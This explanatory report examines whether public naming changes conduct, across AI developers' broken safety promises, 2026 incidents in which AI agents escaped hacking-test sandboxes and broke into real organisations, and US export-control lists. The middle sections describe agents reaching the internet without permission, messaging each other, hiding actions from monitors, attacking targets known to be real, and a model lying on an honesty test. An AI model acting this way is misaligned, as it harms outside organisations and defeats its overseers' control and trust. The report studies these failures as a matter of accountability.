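Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised the White House that it would report publicly on significant new models. Reporters noticed the omission in early April. Google replied that the release was experimental and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available.

Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Critics complained that it included little about tests for dangerous capabilities, and Google published more detail later in the spring. The press coverage may have hurried Google, but the company had already said a card was coming and might have published it then anyway.

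On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, which asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The letter came more than four months after Google published the model card, so it could only influence how Google handled later models.

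Google's record after the letter is mixed. In February 2026 it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. A week earlier, however, it had updated Deep Think, a mode for difficult reasoning problems, without publishing a new safety evaluation. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's own framework required a new evaluation after a material increase in performance.

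Gallagher wrote *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that made several of the accusations described here. According to Gallagher, Google told the group that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said additional evaluations had confirmed the mode was safe. When Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, the public had used an unannounced model for a week without its safety report, but Google has not confirmed this.

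### xAI's missed deadline

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the international AI summit in Paris, in February 2025, to publish a safety framework. That month, xAI published a draft that Gallagher describes as largely placeholders, and said it would release a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline, which fell on 10 May. The Midas Project pointed this out, and news outlets reported it.

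xAI published a fuller framework on 20 August, 102 days after its own deadline and six months after the one set at Seoul. The delay makes it unlikely that the accusation in May was decisive. Over the summer, researchers at competing companies had also criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a system card, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

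xAI's new framework contained an unusually clear rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher argues that dishonesty could be more dangerous in coding models, since they often act with less supervision. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just inside the limit.

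xAI therefore corrected the violation it had been accused of, which was failing to publish a framework. But the framework did not stop it from releasing a model that appeared to break its central rule.

### The other Seoul signatories

In February 2025 the Midas Project checked the 16 companies that originally signed the Seoul commitments and found that ten had fallen short. Naming so many at once makes it easier for each company to ignore the criticism, because none stands out.

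The deadline probably had more effect than the accusation. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in the days around the Paris summit. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks during 2025. Some of those companies had never been accused of missing the deadline.

Some companies had not responded after more than a year. Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, but the Future of Life Institute found that neither had a published framework in June 2026. Mistral is French and Z.ai is Chinese, so they may have less to fear from an American watchdog than companies whose employees and customers read American news.

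### OpenAI and California's safety law

The accusation against OpenAI was more serious because it was of breaking a law. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February and classified it as a high cybersecurity risk. Five days later the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that the company's framework required.

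Fortune (2026) describes these safeguards as protection against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune, OpenAI read it as requiring them only when that risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work on a task for a long time without help.

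OpenAI said it was complying with the law. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. According to Gallagher, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler concluded that the wording was clear and that OpenAI's reading was wrong. Under OpenAI's reading, whether the safeguards apply depends on the model's long-range autonomy, which the company says it has no robust way to measure.

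The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating, and by December 2026 no action over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public. The lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November concerns the attack on Hugging Face and relies on statutes other than SB 53. The claim that OpenAI broke SB 53 therefore remains an allegation, and there is no public sign that OpenAI added the disputed safeguards in response to the allegation.

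A similar dispute followed in July 2026. The Midas Project and Encode, an advocacy group, told Fortune that the OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face attack appeared to have reached the framework's "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. The framework requires certain safeguards at that level before development can continue. Outsiders could again compare events with the published text, but OpenAI decided which level applied.

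### Documents and safeguards

| Company and accuser | Promise | Company's reply | Time until a change | What changed | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: reporters, April 2025; 60 UK parliamentarians, August 2025 | Report on significant new models | The release was experimental; later, that it was keeping its commitments | 22 days after release | Short model card, with more detail later | Late correction |
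| xAI: Midas Project, May 2025 | Revised framework by 10 May 2025 | No public explanation at the time | 102 days after the deadline | Fuller framework | Correction of the missed deadline, but cosmetic for model releases |
| Ten Seoul signatories: Midas Project, February 2025 | Framework by February 2025 | No joint reply | Varied; two signatories had none after 16 months | More published frameworks | Partial correction |
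| Google: Midas Project, February 2026 | New evaluation after a material gain in performance | Earlier evaluations applied; later, that it had done more | 7 days after release | Model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unclear |
| OpenAI: Midas Project, February 2026 | Extra safeguards for high cybersecurity risk | The wording was ambiguous and it had complied | None known by December 2026 | Nothing known | No known correction |

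In every case where something changed, the change was that the developer published a document, which is easy to demand and to supply. OpenAI's accusers demanded a safeguard that might have delayed a product, and the result was a dispute over wording.

Publishing a document can still correct a violation. A company that promised a model card keeps that promise by publishing one, and outsiders can use the card to catch later violations. Critics could accuse xAI of a violation over Grok Code Fast 1 only because the company had published a numerical limit. But the five cases in the table are too few to show how often naming changes conduct, especially because accusations that attracted no attention are missing.

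### When accusations discourage promises

A public list of developers that broke safety promises may punish the wrong companies. A developer that makes ten checkable promises and breaks two will appear on it, while one that makes no promises never will, even if its models are more dangerous. Developers could respond by promising less, or by wording their promises too vaguely for anyone to prove a violation.

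The decision rule for when a violation pays can be extended to cover this. Let C be the cost of keeping a promise and W the reputational loss from openly withdrawing it, and leave legal penalties aside. A company that breaks the promise expects to lose qR, the chance of being named multiplied by the loss if it is. The company will keep its promise only if

C < qR and C < W

Suppose keeping a promise would delay a model and cost the company $500 million. If the company breaks the promise, it has a 50% chance of being named and losing $2 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. If withdrawing the promise would cost only $100 million, the company will withdraw it. To change that decision, critics would have to make withdrawal more costly, because doubling the penalty for breaking the promise would not affect it.

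Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in 2023, is the most important test. In it, the company promised to pause development if it could not adequately safeguard a dangerous model. In February 2026 it released a third version that dropped the pledge. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic will now only consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. The new version also added commitments to outside review, including of Anthropic's risk reports.

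### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model was dangerous could have forced a very expensive slowdown. Karnofsky did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

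His concern resembles the problem in Massachusetts, where some water suppliers avoided violations by taking extra samples. If one test result would stop a company from selling its product, its staff have a reason to interpret the result favourably. Without the pledge, staff can more easily report danger honestly, but the report no longer triggers the most important action it was supposed to.

Critics think competition explains the change but does not excuse it. Gallagher argues that the old policy failed because it bound only Anthropic, and concludes that developers should not write their own rules. She also cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

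That reviewer may blame Anthropic too much. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's conclusion that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI gave itself room to relax its safeguards in response to competitors. All four companies faced the same competition, so they may have reached similar decisions separately.

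### Was Anthropic afraid of being accused?

In the statements Gallagher quotes, neither Kaplan nor Karnofsky mentions watchdogs, bad publicity or the risk of being caught breaking a promise. Both discuss what the company would lose by slowing down, which is C in the inequality. The statements therefore provide no evidence that fear of public naming affected the decision.

Public naming may have had an indirect effect on Anthropic. Karnofsky described pressure to declare that models were safe, partly because an honest finding of danger would have forced Anthropic either to slow down or to continue and visibly break its promise. If nobody had cared about a broken promise, Anthropic could have ignored the pledge without rewriting it. That is an inference about its motives, though, and the company may simply have wanted its policy to describe what it intended to do.

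There is better evidence that Anthropic wanted to limit its legal exposure. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no required safeguards for each. The detailed promises remained in the voluntary policy. A company that feared being sued over a promise would have good reason to arrange its documents this way, but Gallagher infers this purpose from the documents and their timing.

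Anthropic seems to have lost little by withdrawing the pledge, so W in the inequality appears to have been small. The institute's reviewers criticised the change and asked the company to reverse it, but still gave Anthropic the highest grades overall and for its safety framework. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. However, days after the rewrite, the company also won public support by refusing to loosen its limits on military use, so any customers who objected to the new policy would be hard to detect.

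Developers can also respond by asking for rules that bind their competitors. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California for more regulation after its own security incidents (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). With a binding rule, a developer that keeps a safety promise would no longer be at a disadvantage to competitors that never made one, but a company can call for regulation long before it has to comply with any.

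### Grading companies that promise nothing

Scorecards can avoid penalizing companies for making promises if they grade every important developer against the same standard. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the White House commitments, so a company could avoid being scored by never signing. The AI Safety Index also includes companies that have promised very little. DeepSeek and Mistral, neither of which had published a safety framework, both received an F for safety frameworks and an F overall.

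Making promises earned companies only slightly better grades. xAI got a D for safety frameworks, while Z.ai and Alibaba, which had not published one, got a D-. But xAI's overall score was lower than theirs, partly because reviewers gave it an F for harms its products had already caused, including sexualised images of children. That seems reasonable if the purpose is to grade safety, since a company shouldn't be able to make up for a dangerous product by publishing a policy.

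The more points a company can earn by signing pledges, the more reason it has to sign ones it doesn't expect to keep. The index counts whether a company signed the Seoul commitments, and companies without frameworks earned a little credit in that area for signing such pledges, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic".

Low grades have not yet led the companies with the fewest safety commitments to make more. DeepSeek received an F in July 2025 and still had no published framework in June 2026. When the first edition came out, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said its purpose was "not to shame anybody", according to an article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. A bad grade can influence a company only if its customers, employees or regulators take notice of the grade.

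## AI developers whose systems broke into other organisations

AI developers usually test how well a powerful model can hack before they release it. In these tests, agents attack a target inside a sealed environment, often with some normal safeguards switched off. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached the internet during such tests and broke into real organisations.

These companies learned what their agents had done only afterwards, whereas a developer that skips a promised safety document knows it at the time. In most cases the public found out later than the companies did, so the dates help to separate the effect of discovering a failure from the effect of publicity.

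| Company | Break-in | Company knew | Public knew | First known change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, without OpenAI's name; 21 July, with it | 20 July |
| Anthropic (three organisations) | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | 23 July |
| Anthropic (a fourth case) | January | August | September | Already under way |
| Meta | Exact date unclear | Probably late July | 5 August | By mid-September, at its testing contractor |
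| Google | May | Late July | Mid-September | Weeks earlier, at the same contractor |
| OpenAI (Australian Medicare portal) | June | August | By 6 October | No clear date |

In the cases where the dates are clear, developers first changed their conduct before the public knew which company was responsible. Publicity could still have been a cause, because managers who expect a story to come out have a reason to act before it does.

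### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were misusing a shared internal service, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the service, OpenAI took it offline and closed the gaps it had found. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found another way out.

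Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. For five days, the attack was public but nobody had named OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and the next day it connected them to the attack.

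OpenAI stopped the tests that day and cut much of the test environment off from the internet. It admitted responsibility on 21 July, shut down the family of models behind most of the attack by 23 July, and stopped all training of the main model on 25 July. The first of these measures came before OpenAI was publicly named, so it can't have been a response to naming. But Hugging Face had already found an internal OpenAI address in its investigation, so OpenAI could expect Hugging Face or the police to identify it soon.

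Shutting down the main model did OpenAI relatively little harm, because the company had never planned to release it. On 18 August OpenAI announced a more disruptive step, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for the models it was preparing to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes significant costs and delays to its research. The largest planned training run was still on hold when that post appeared on 26 August, and OpenAI later said it had restarted the run on 28 August.

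By the time of the pause, OpenAI had faced weeks of press coverage. It had also been preparing Astra, a model with much stronger hacking abilities, which it cited as a separate reason for strengthening its safeguards. The pause might have happened without the attack, though probably not in the same form.

Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how the agents behaved. Two staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises for the study. OpenAI is still the only source for the dates on which its managers learned of the earlier warnings.

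### How one disclosure led to others

OpenAI's disclosure of a break-in prompted Anthropic to look for similar ones, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs and, after seeing signs of a problem, stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had identified break-ins at three organisations. It told them and Irregular, its Israeli testing contractor, on 27 July, although it had trouble reaching one of the three. It published its findings on 30 July.

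The tests stopped a week before there was any publicity about Anthropic, so that publicity can't explain why they stopped. Publicity about OpenAI explains why Anthropic began the review that found the break-ins. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so without the review the break-ins might never have come to light.

Irregular, which had run the tests in which Anthropic's models got out, told the other affected companies about similar break-ins in late July. Meta disclosed its case on 5 August, six days after Anthropic. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Meta said its model had neither escaped a secure environment nor carried out an advanced attack. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also connects Irregular with the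 Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI reported that the attack happened during its own internal testing.

Anthropic found the fourth break-in by its systems in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Preparing for this outside inspection led the company to a case that its own search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and reported no further cases of similar or greater severity.

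In September Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had said that the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and that the models had believed they were in a simulation. That account had helped it distinguish its incidents from OpenAI's. After further tests, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had dismissed good evidence that their targets were real. A company that discloses quickly may therefore publish a flattering account before it knows what happened.

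### Google and the Australian Medicare portal

Irregular told Google in late July that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Google made sure the companies knew, and The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google also notified authorities. Google made no public announcement for about seven weeks, until the Wall Street Journal reported the break-ins. Google told the Guardian that the break-ins had not required public disclosure because the models did no damage.

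Publicity forced Google to admit what had happened, but there is no sign that it changed how Google tests its models. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google said it had worked with its testing partner on changes to the tests. When the story came out, Irregular said it had fixed all known problems "weeks ago". The fixes therefore came after private notice but before the publicity, as some of the improvements in the Gender Shades case may have.

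OpenAI was slower to report an Australian case. In June its agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. On 6 October an OpenAI executive called the company's response "not good enough".

By contrast, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic had notified the three organisations its models had entered three days after identifying the break-ins. Hugging Face was already looking for its attacker, which gave OpenAI a reason to hurry. Anthropic had no such pressure, because the organisations it reached had not known about the break-ins. Companies can therefore have reasons other than public attention to report a break-in promptly.

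OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents by 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Criticism over the Australian case may have sped up these notifications. But OpenAI had been reviewing its agents' activity since July, and a review on that scale would have produced many notifications anyway.

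### Whether it paid to disclose first

The closest comparison is between Anthropic and Google. Irregular ran the tests for both, each company initially had three break-ins to explain, and both knew about them by the end of July. Anthropic published its findings, whereas Google waited until a newspaper found out.

Anthropic gained little visible credit for going first. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) presented it as the second major AI developer that month to make such an admission. US senator Bernie Sanders demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic pause development because their disclosures suggested they could no longer control their models. Google avoided that demand because it had not disclosed its own case. When that case came out, the headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) added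 that Google had "kept it quiet for months", although Google had known for less than two months.

Anthropic's openness also exposed it to an unflattering comparison. ETV Bharat reported that Claude, unlike Gemini, did not stop once it realised it was accessing real companies, but one of the three Claude models did stop. Reporters could discuss what the other two had done because Anthropic had described it in detail. The claim that Gemini always stopped comes from Google.

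But the cases differed in seriousness. One Claude model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and another kept attacking a company after recognising that it was real. So Anthropic might have received worse treatment than Google even if both had disclosed on the same day.

OpenAI received some goodwill for coming forward. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the same day that he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its account, then listed how its own incidents differed. But OpenAI's report also gave critics evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) used it to show that the company had failed to act on earlier warnings. California later sued OpenAI despite the disclosure, and the FTC demanded documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

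The decision rule can be adapted to show when disclosure is worthwhile. Let D be the reputational loss from disclosing at once and E the loss if somebody else exposes the company. With q again as the chance of public naming, and leaving legal penalties aside, disclosure is cheaper if

D < qE

Suppose disclosure would cost a company $100 million and the chance of exposure is 25%. The company is better off disclosing only if exposure by someone else would cost it more than $400 million. For Google the chance of exposure was probably higher than 25%, because Irregular, the three companies and the authorities all knew. Its silence would still make financial sense if its managers expected about as much blame whether Google disclosed or was exposed. Critics who want developers to come forward would have to treat the ones they expose noticeably worse than those that confess.

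### Why the companies changed course

Changes Anthropic made in the spring, before anyone knew about the break-ins, suggest that concern about technical problems can be enough to change a developer's conduct without public naming. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month from April, after faulty training tasks began to outpace its checks. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated them only after repairs. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features.

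Anthropic dates the move of 150 engineers to the spring and says most teams had met their goals by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* nevertheless listed the move among Anthropic's responses, so readers could easily have thought the break-ins caused it. However, Anthropic published its account a month after its break-ins became news, when it had strong reason to show that it had been careful all along.

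The Hugging Face attack alarmed people outside OpenAI too. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. OpenAI did not act decisively before July, although some of its staff had seen agents reach the internet in late May. Other staff let the test continue in June. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the early July outage did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other. Its much stronger response later that month could reflect publicity, but by then managers also knew that the agents had attacked a real company.

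Peer pressure best explains how the discoveries spread. Anthropic said it searched because of OpenAI's disclosure, and it urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. An admission was also less damaging for Meta because two competitors were already on record, and it could present its own case as milder. Google's silence shows that peer pressure was a weak incentive to tell the public.

Fear of regulation is the hardest explanation to test for the companies' conduct over the summer, because the political reaction began almost as soon as they disclosed the break-ins. The discovery made on 23 July explains why Anthropic halted its tests that day much better than fear of regulation does. That fear is a more plausible reason for the promises developers made in September, after lawmakers had started calling for them to slow down.

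### The second pause and the withheld model

Most of the summer's emergency measures were temporary, and the autumn's promises lasted in different forms.

| Step | Made public | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's halt to hacking tests | 30 July | Ended by 31 August, with new rules for testers |
| OpenAI's first training pause | 18 August | Ended; largest run restarted on 28 August |
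| Pledges to embed outside evaluators | 12 September | Temporary reviews |
| OpenAI's second training pause | 25 September | Ended on 1 October, with stricter isolation |
| OpenAI's withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | October release dropped |
| White House accord | 29 September | Extended with target dates |

Anthropic resumed its hacking tests with an automatic monitor that can block an agent's action, end the task and alert a human. It asked outside testers to keep agents off the internet by default and to watch them in real time. It had also restarted most of its paused reinforcement learning by the end of August, although some high-risk environments remained closed.

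On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. In one case, agents found access keys for government data, though they gathered only public information. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, alleged that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. The company announced its second pause within hours of the disclosure, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. This timing makes the pause look at first like a response to bad publicity.

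The dates suggest another cause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore began around 20 September, five days before the announcement. OpenAI attributed the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. If OpenAI stopped only the affected training run at first and the rest on 25 September, publicity may still have influenced how much training it paused.

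This episode is the best evidence that OpenAI's conduct had changed. In late May a team saw agents gain internet access, but training continued. In September a model gained limited access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Under rules it had announced in August, staff who received the most severe alerts were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The episode also shows that the summer's fixes were not enough, since a model got out again less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan to prevent it.

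OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before resuming. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes OpenAI's move to offline environments for training and evaluation, a stricter measure than the partial restrictions that had failed.

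OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. It had promised to restart only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but it alone decided when that condition was met, and for three weeks the public had no way to know that the pause was over. A promise to pause is weak if outsiders can't observe the pause, because they can't accuse the company of ending it too early.

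On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most powerful model, because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Withholding a finished product means giving up sales, which none of the companies accused over missing safety documents had to do. Outsiders had not seen the test result, so nobody could have named OpenAI for it. But after a summer of bad publicity, managers also knew how much another escape would harm the company.

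### Outside evaluators

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Peer pressure produced this second promise quickly, perhaps because hosting evaluators costs a company far less than slowing down.

Outsiders got more access than before. METR's investigators had spent six days at OpenAI in the summer, and METR afterwards argued that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. In September Anthropic announced an eight-week agreement that lets METR see transcripts from well outside the dates of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The two sides can extend the agreement. But METR's task is to investigate four past break-ins, which is narrower than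 the continuing presence Amodei promised.

METR and Redwood Research had also carried out a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026. On 22 October they reported several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired everything that affected the safeguards on its products, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, so they could not tell whether the repairs were real or cosmetic.

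### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok. The one-page accord is voluntary. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), it covers internal controls on models, a team inside each company to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and board oversight.

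The break-ins clearly shaped the accord, which asks companies to prevent their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. Nvidia signed even though it was not among the developers whose agents had broken out, so the accord was not simply a response by companies that others had named. All six companies had an interest in showing that the industry could police itself while lawmakers were calling for restrictions, which fits Egorov and Harstad's model of self-regulation.

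It is less clear how much they had to fear from Washington. Three days before the signing, Condon reported that Trump had said the US would not be "putting on brakes". But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, and states could still act on their own.

The companies and the government added deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each signatory agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each company will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance.

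The accord is easier to check than the 2023 White House commitments because it sets dates, such as New Year for having an auditor. The dates do less to ensure that the controls are good, because the minimum standards are internal. In early December none of the deadlines had passed, so nobody could yet accuse a signatory of missing one.

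## How the US government names export-control violators

Watchdog groups, journalists and developers disclosed most of the safety failures described so far. In export enforcement, the US government does much of the naming. It has five ways to do this, which the table lists from weakest to strongest legal effect.

| Instrument | What the government publishes, and when | What the named party loses | How it gets off |
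|---|---|---|---|
| Boycott Requester List | Name and country, in periodic updates | Nothing in law | It certifies that it has stopped, or BIS learns that the report was wrong |
| Unverified List | Name and address, after an inspection fails or never happens | Exemptions from licensing | It shows BIS that it is a legitimate buyer, normally by passing an inspection |
| Charging letter and settlement | The allegations and the penalty, usually together at the end | Money, and sometimes export privileges | It pays and meets the terms |
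| Entity List | Name and licence terms, when BIS adds it | Controlled US goods, unless BIS grants a licence | Every agency on a committee agrees to remove it |
| Criminal indictment | Detailed accusations, often at the time of arrest | Money, and for individuals their freedom, if a court convicts | Acquittal or dismissal |

### A list that carries almost no penalty

Since March 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published the names of foreign companies and organisations that asked American businesses to take part in a boycott, usually the Arab League's boycott of Israel. A buyer might demand a certificate that goods contain no Israeli parts. BIS says Americans may still deal with anyone on the list. But they must report boycott requests and are sometimes forbidden to comply with them, so they can use the list to see whose contracts to read closely.

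The boycott requester list kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the closest thing in export enforcement to publicity without a penalty, and some of the named parties did change. By April 2025, more than 65 had agreed to drop boycott terms from their dealings with Americans, according to the bureau's *BIS Updates Boycott Requester List* (2025). That month BIS removed 18 parties that had certified they had stopped using such terms, including the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Wistron. Matthew Axelrod, who then ran export enforcement at BIS, had already claimed that the list "changed behavior", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds Entities Removes Others From Boycott Requester List* (2024).

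Deleting a clause from a contract takes very little effort, though, even less than gathering the more varied photographs that improved the face analysis software. A company could also stop asking for the certificate but quietly keep avoiding Israeli goods. BIS also keeps adding new names. In three updates from October 2024 to April 2025, it added 104 parties and removed about 60. Some of the additions may reflect better reporting by American companies. BIS has no figures for companies it never listed, so nobody can say how many companies would have dropped the clause without being named.

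BIS also named many parties by mistake. It compiles the list from reports that American companies file, so each entry starts as an allegation. In June 2024 it removed 127 parties, either because American companies had misidentified them or because they had dropped the boycott language, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Urges Traders to Review Updated List of Companies Making Boycott Requests* (2024). BIS did not say how many belonged in each group. But if only slightly more than 65 parties had agreed to stop by the following April, including 18 that month, then at most about 50 of the 127 had changed their conduct. The other 60% or so had probably been misidentified.

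### Chinese companies and the threat of escalation

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inspects some foreign buyers to confirm that they are genuine and still have the goods. If it cannot complete one of these end-use checks, it may put the buyer on the Unverified List. Exporters selling to a listed buyer can no longer use licence exceptions, which allow some controlled goods to be exported without a licence, and for other goods they need a signed statement from the buyer (BIS, *Revisions to the Unverified List*, 2022). By listing a buyer, BIS isn't accusing it of breaking a rule. The buyer may have moved, or its government may have refused to arrange the visit.

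Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023) reports that Axelrod told senators the Chinese government had not scheduled an inspection for more than two years. Chinese companies were already on the public list during that time, but this had not persuaded the government to let inspectors in.

On 7 October 2022 BIS added 31 more Chinese parties to the Unverified List and announced a timetable for delayed inspections. If a foreign government held up an inspection for 60 days, BIS could put the buyer on the Unverified List. If the delay lasted another 60 days, BIS would begin the process of moving the buyer to the Entity List. For parties already on the Unverified List, the second 60 days started immediately, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

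On 6 December, when those 60 days ended, Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said "We are seeing better behavior", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). BIS removed 26 Chinese parties on 16 December after successful inspections and another 27 the following August, according to its *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023). It completed over 130 inspections in China in the year after the announcement, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

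The end of China's Covid restrictions could explain some of this. Axelrod credited the threat but acknowledged that lockdowns had made inspections difficult to arrange, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). China lifted most of its restrictions only in December 2022, so the inspections behind the first 26 removals must have taken place largely before then. The threat is the better explanation for those inspections, though reopening may have mattered as much for the ones in 2023.

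On the day BIS announced the policy, it also removed nine Chinese parties because it had been able to verify them. BIS has not explained this timing. Cooperation may have begun to improve a little before the threat, or officials may have made the threat privately first.

The same policy failed with Russia. BIS moved nine Russian parties from the Unverified List to the Entity List, the first it had added under the new rule, according to LexBlog. It eventually moved every Russian company on the Unverified List. By then the war in Ukraine had already cut Russian companies off from most American technology, so the threat probably had little effect. Chinese companies, by contrast, still had a lot of lawful trade to lose.

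A credible threat to cut off supply apparently led China to admit inspectors, which public listing alone had not done. This is about the closest the export-control record comes to separating the effect of publicity from the effect of penalties. However, it shows a change in a government's conduct, since a listed company can't schedule its own inspection. Some companies also waited months to be removed from the list. Ningbo III Lasers, one of the 31 parties added in October 2022, stayed on it until December 2023, when BIS removed it and three others, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes 4 Chinese Companies From Unverified List* (2023). Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Entities to Unverified List* (2023) reports that BIS added 13 Chinese parties that same month.

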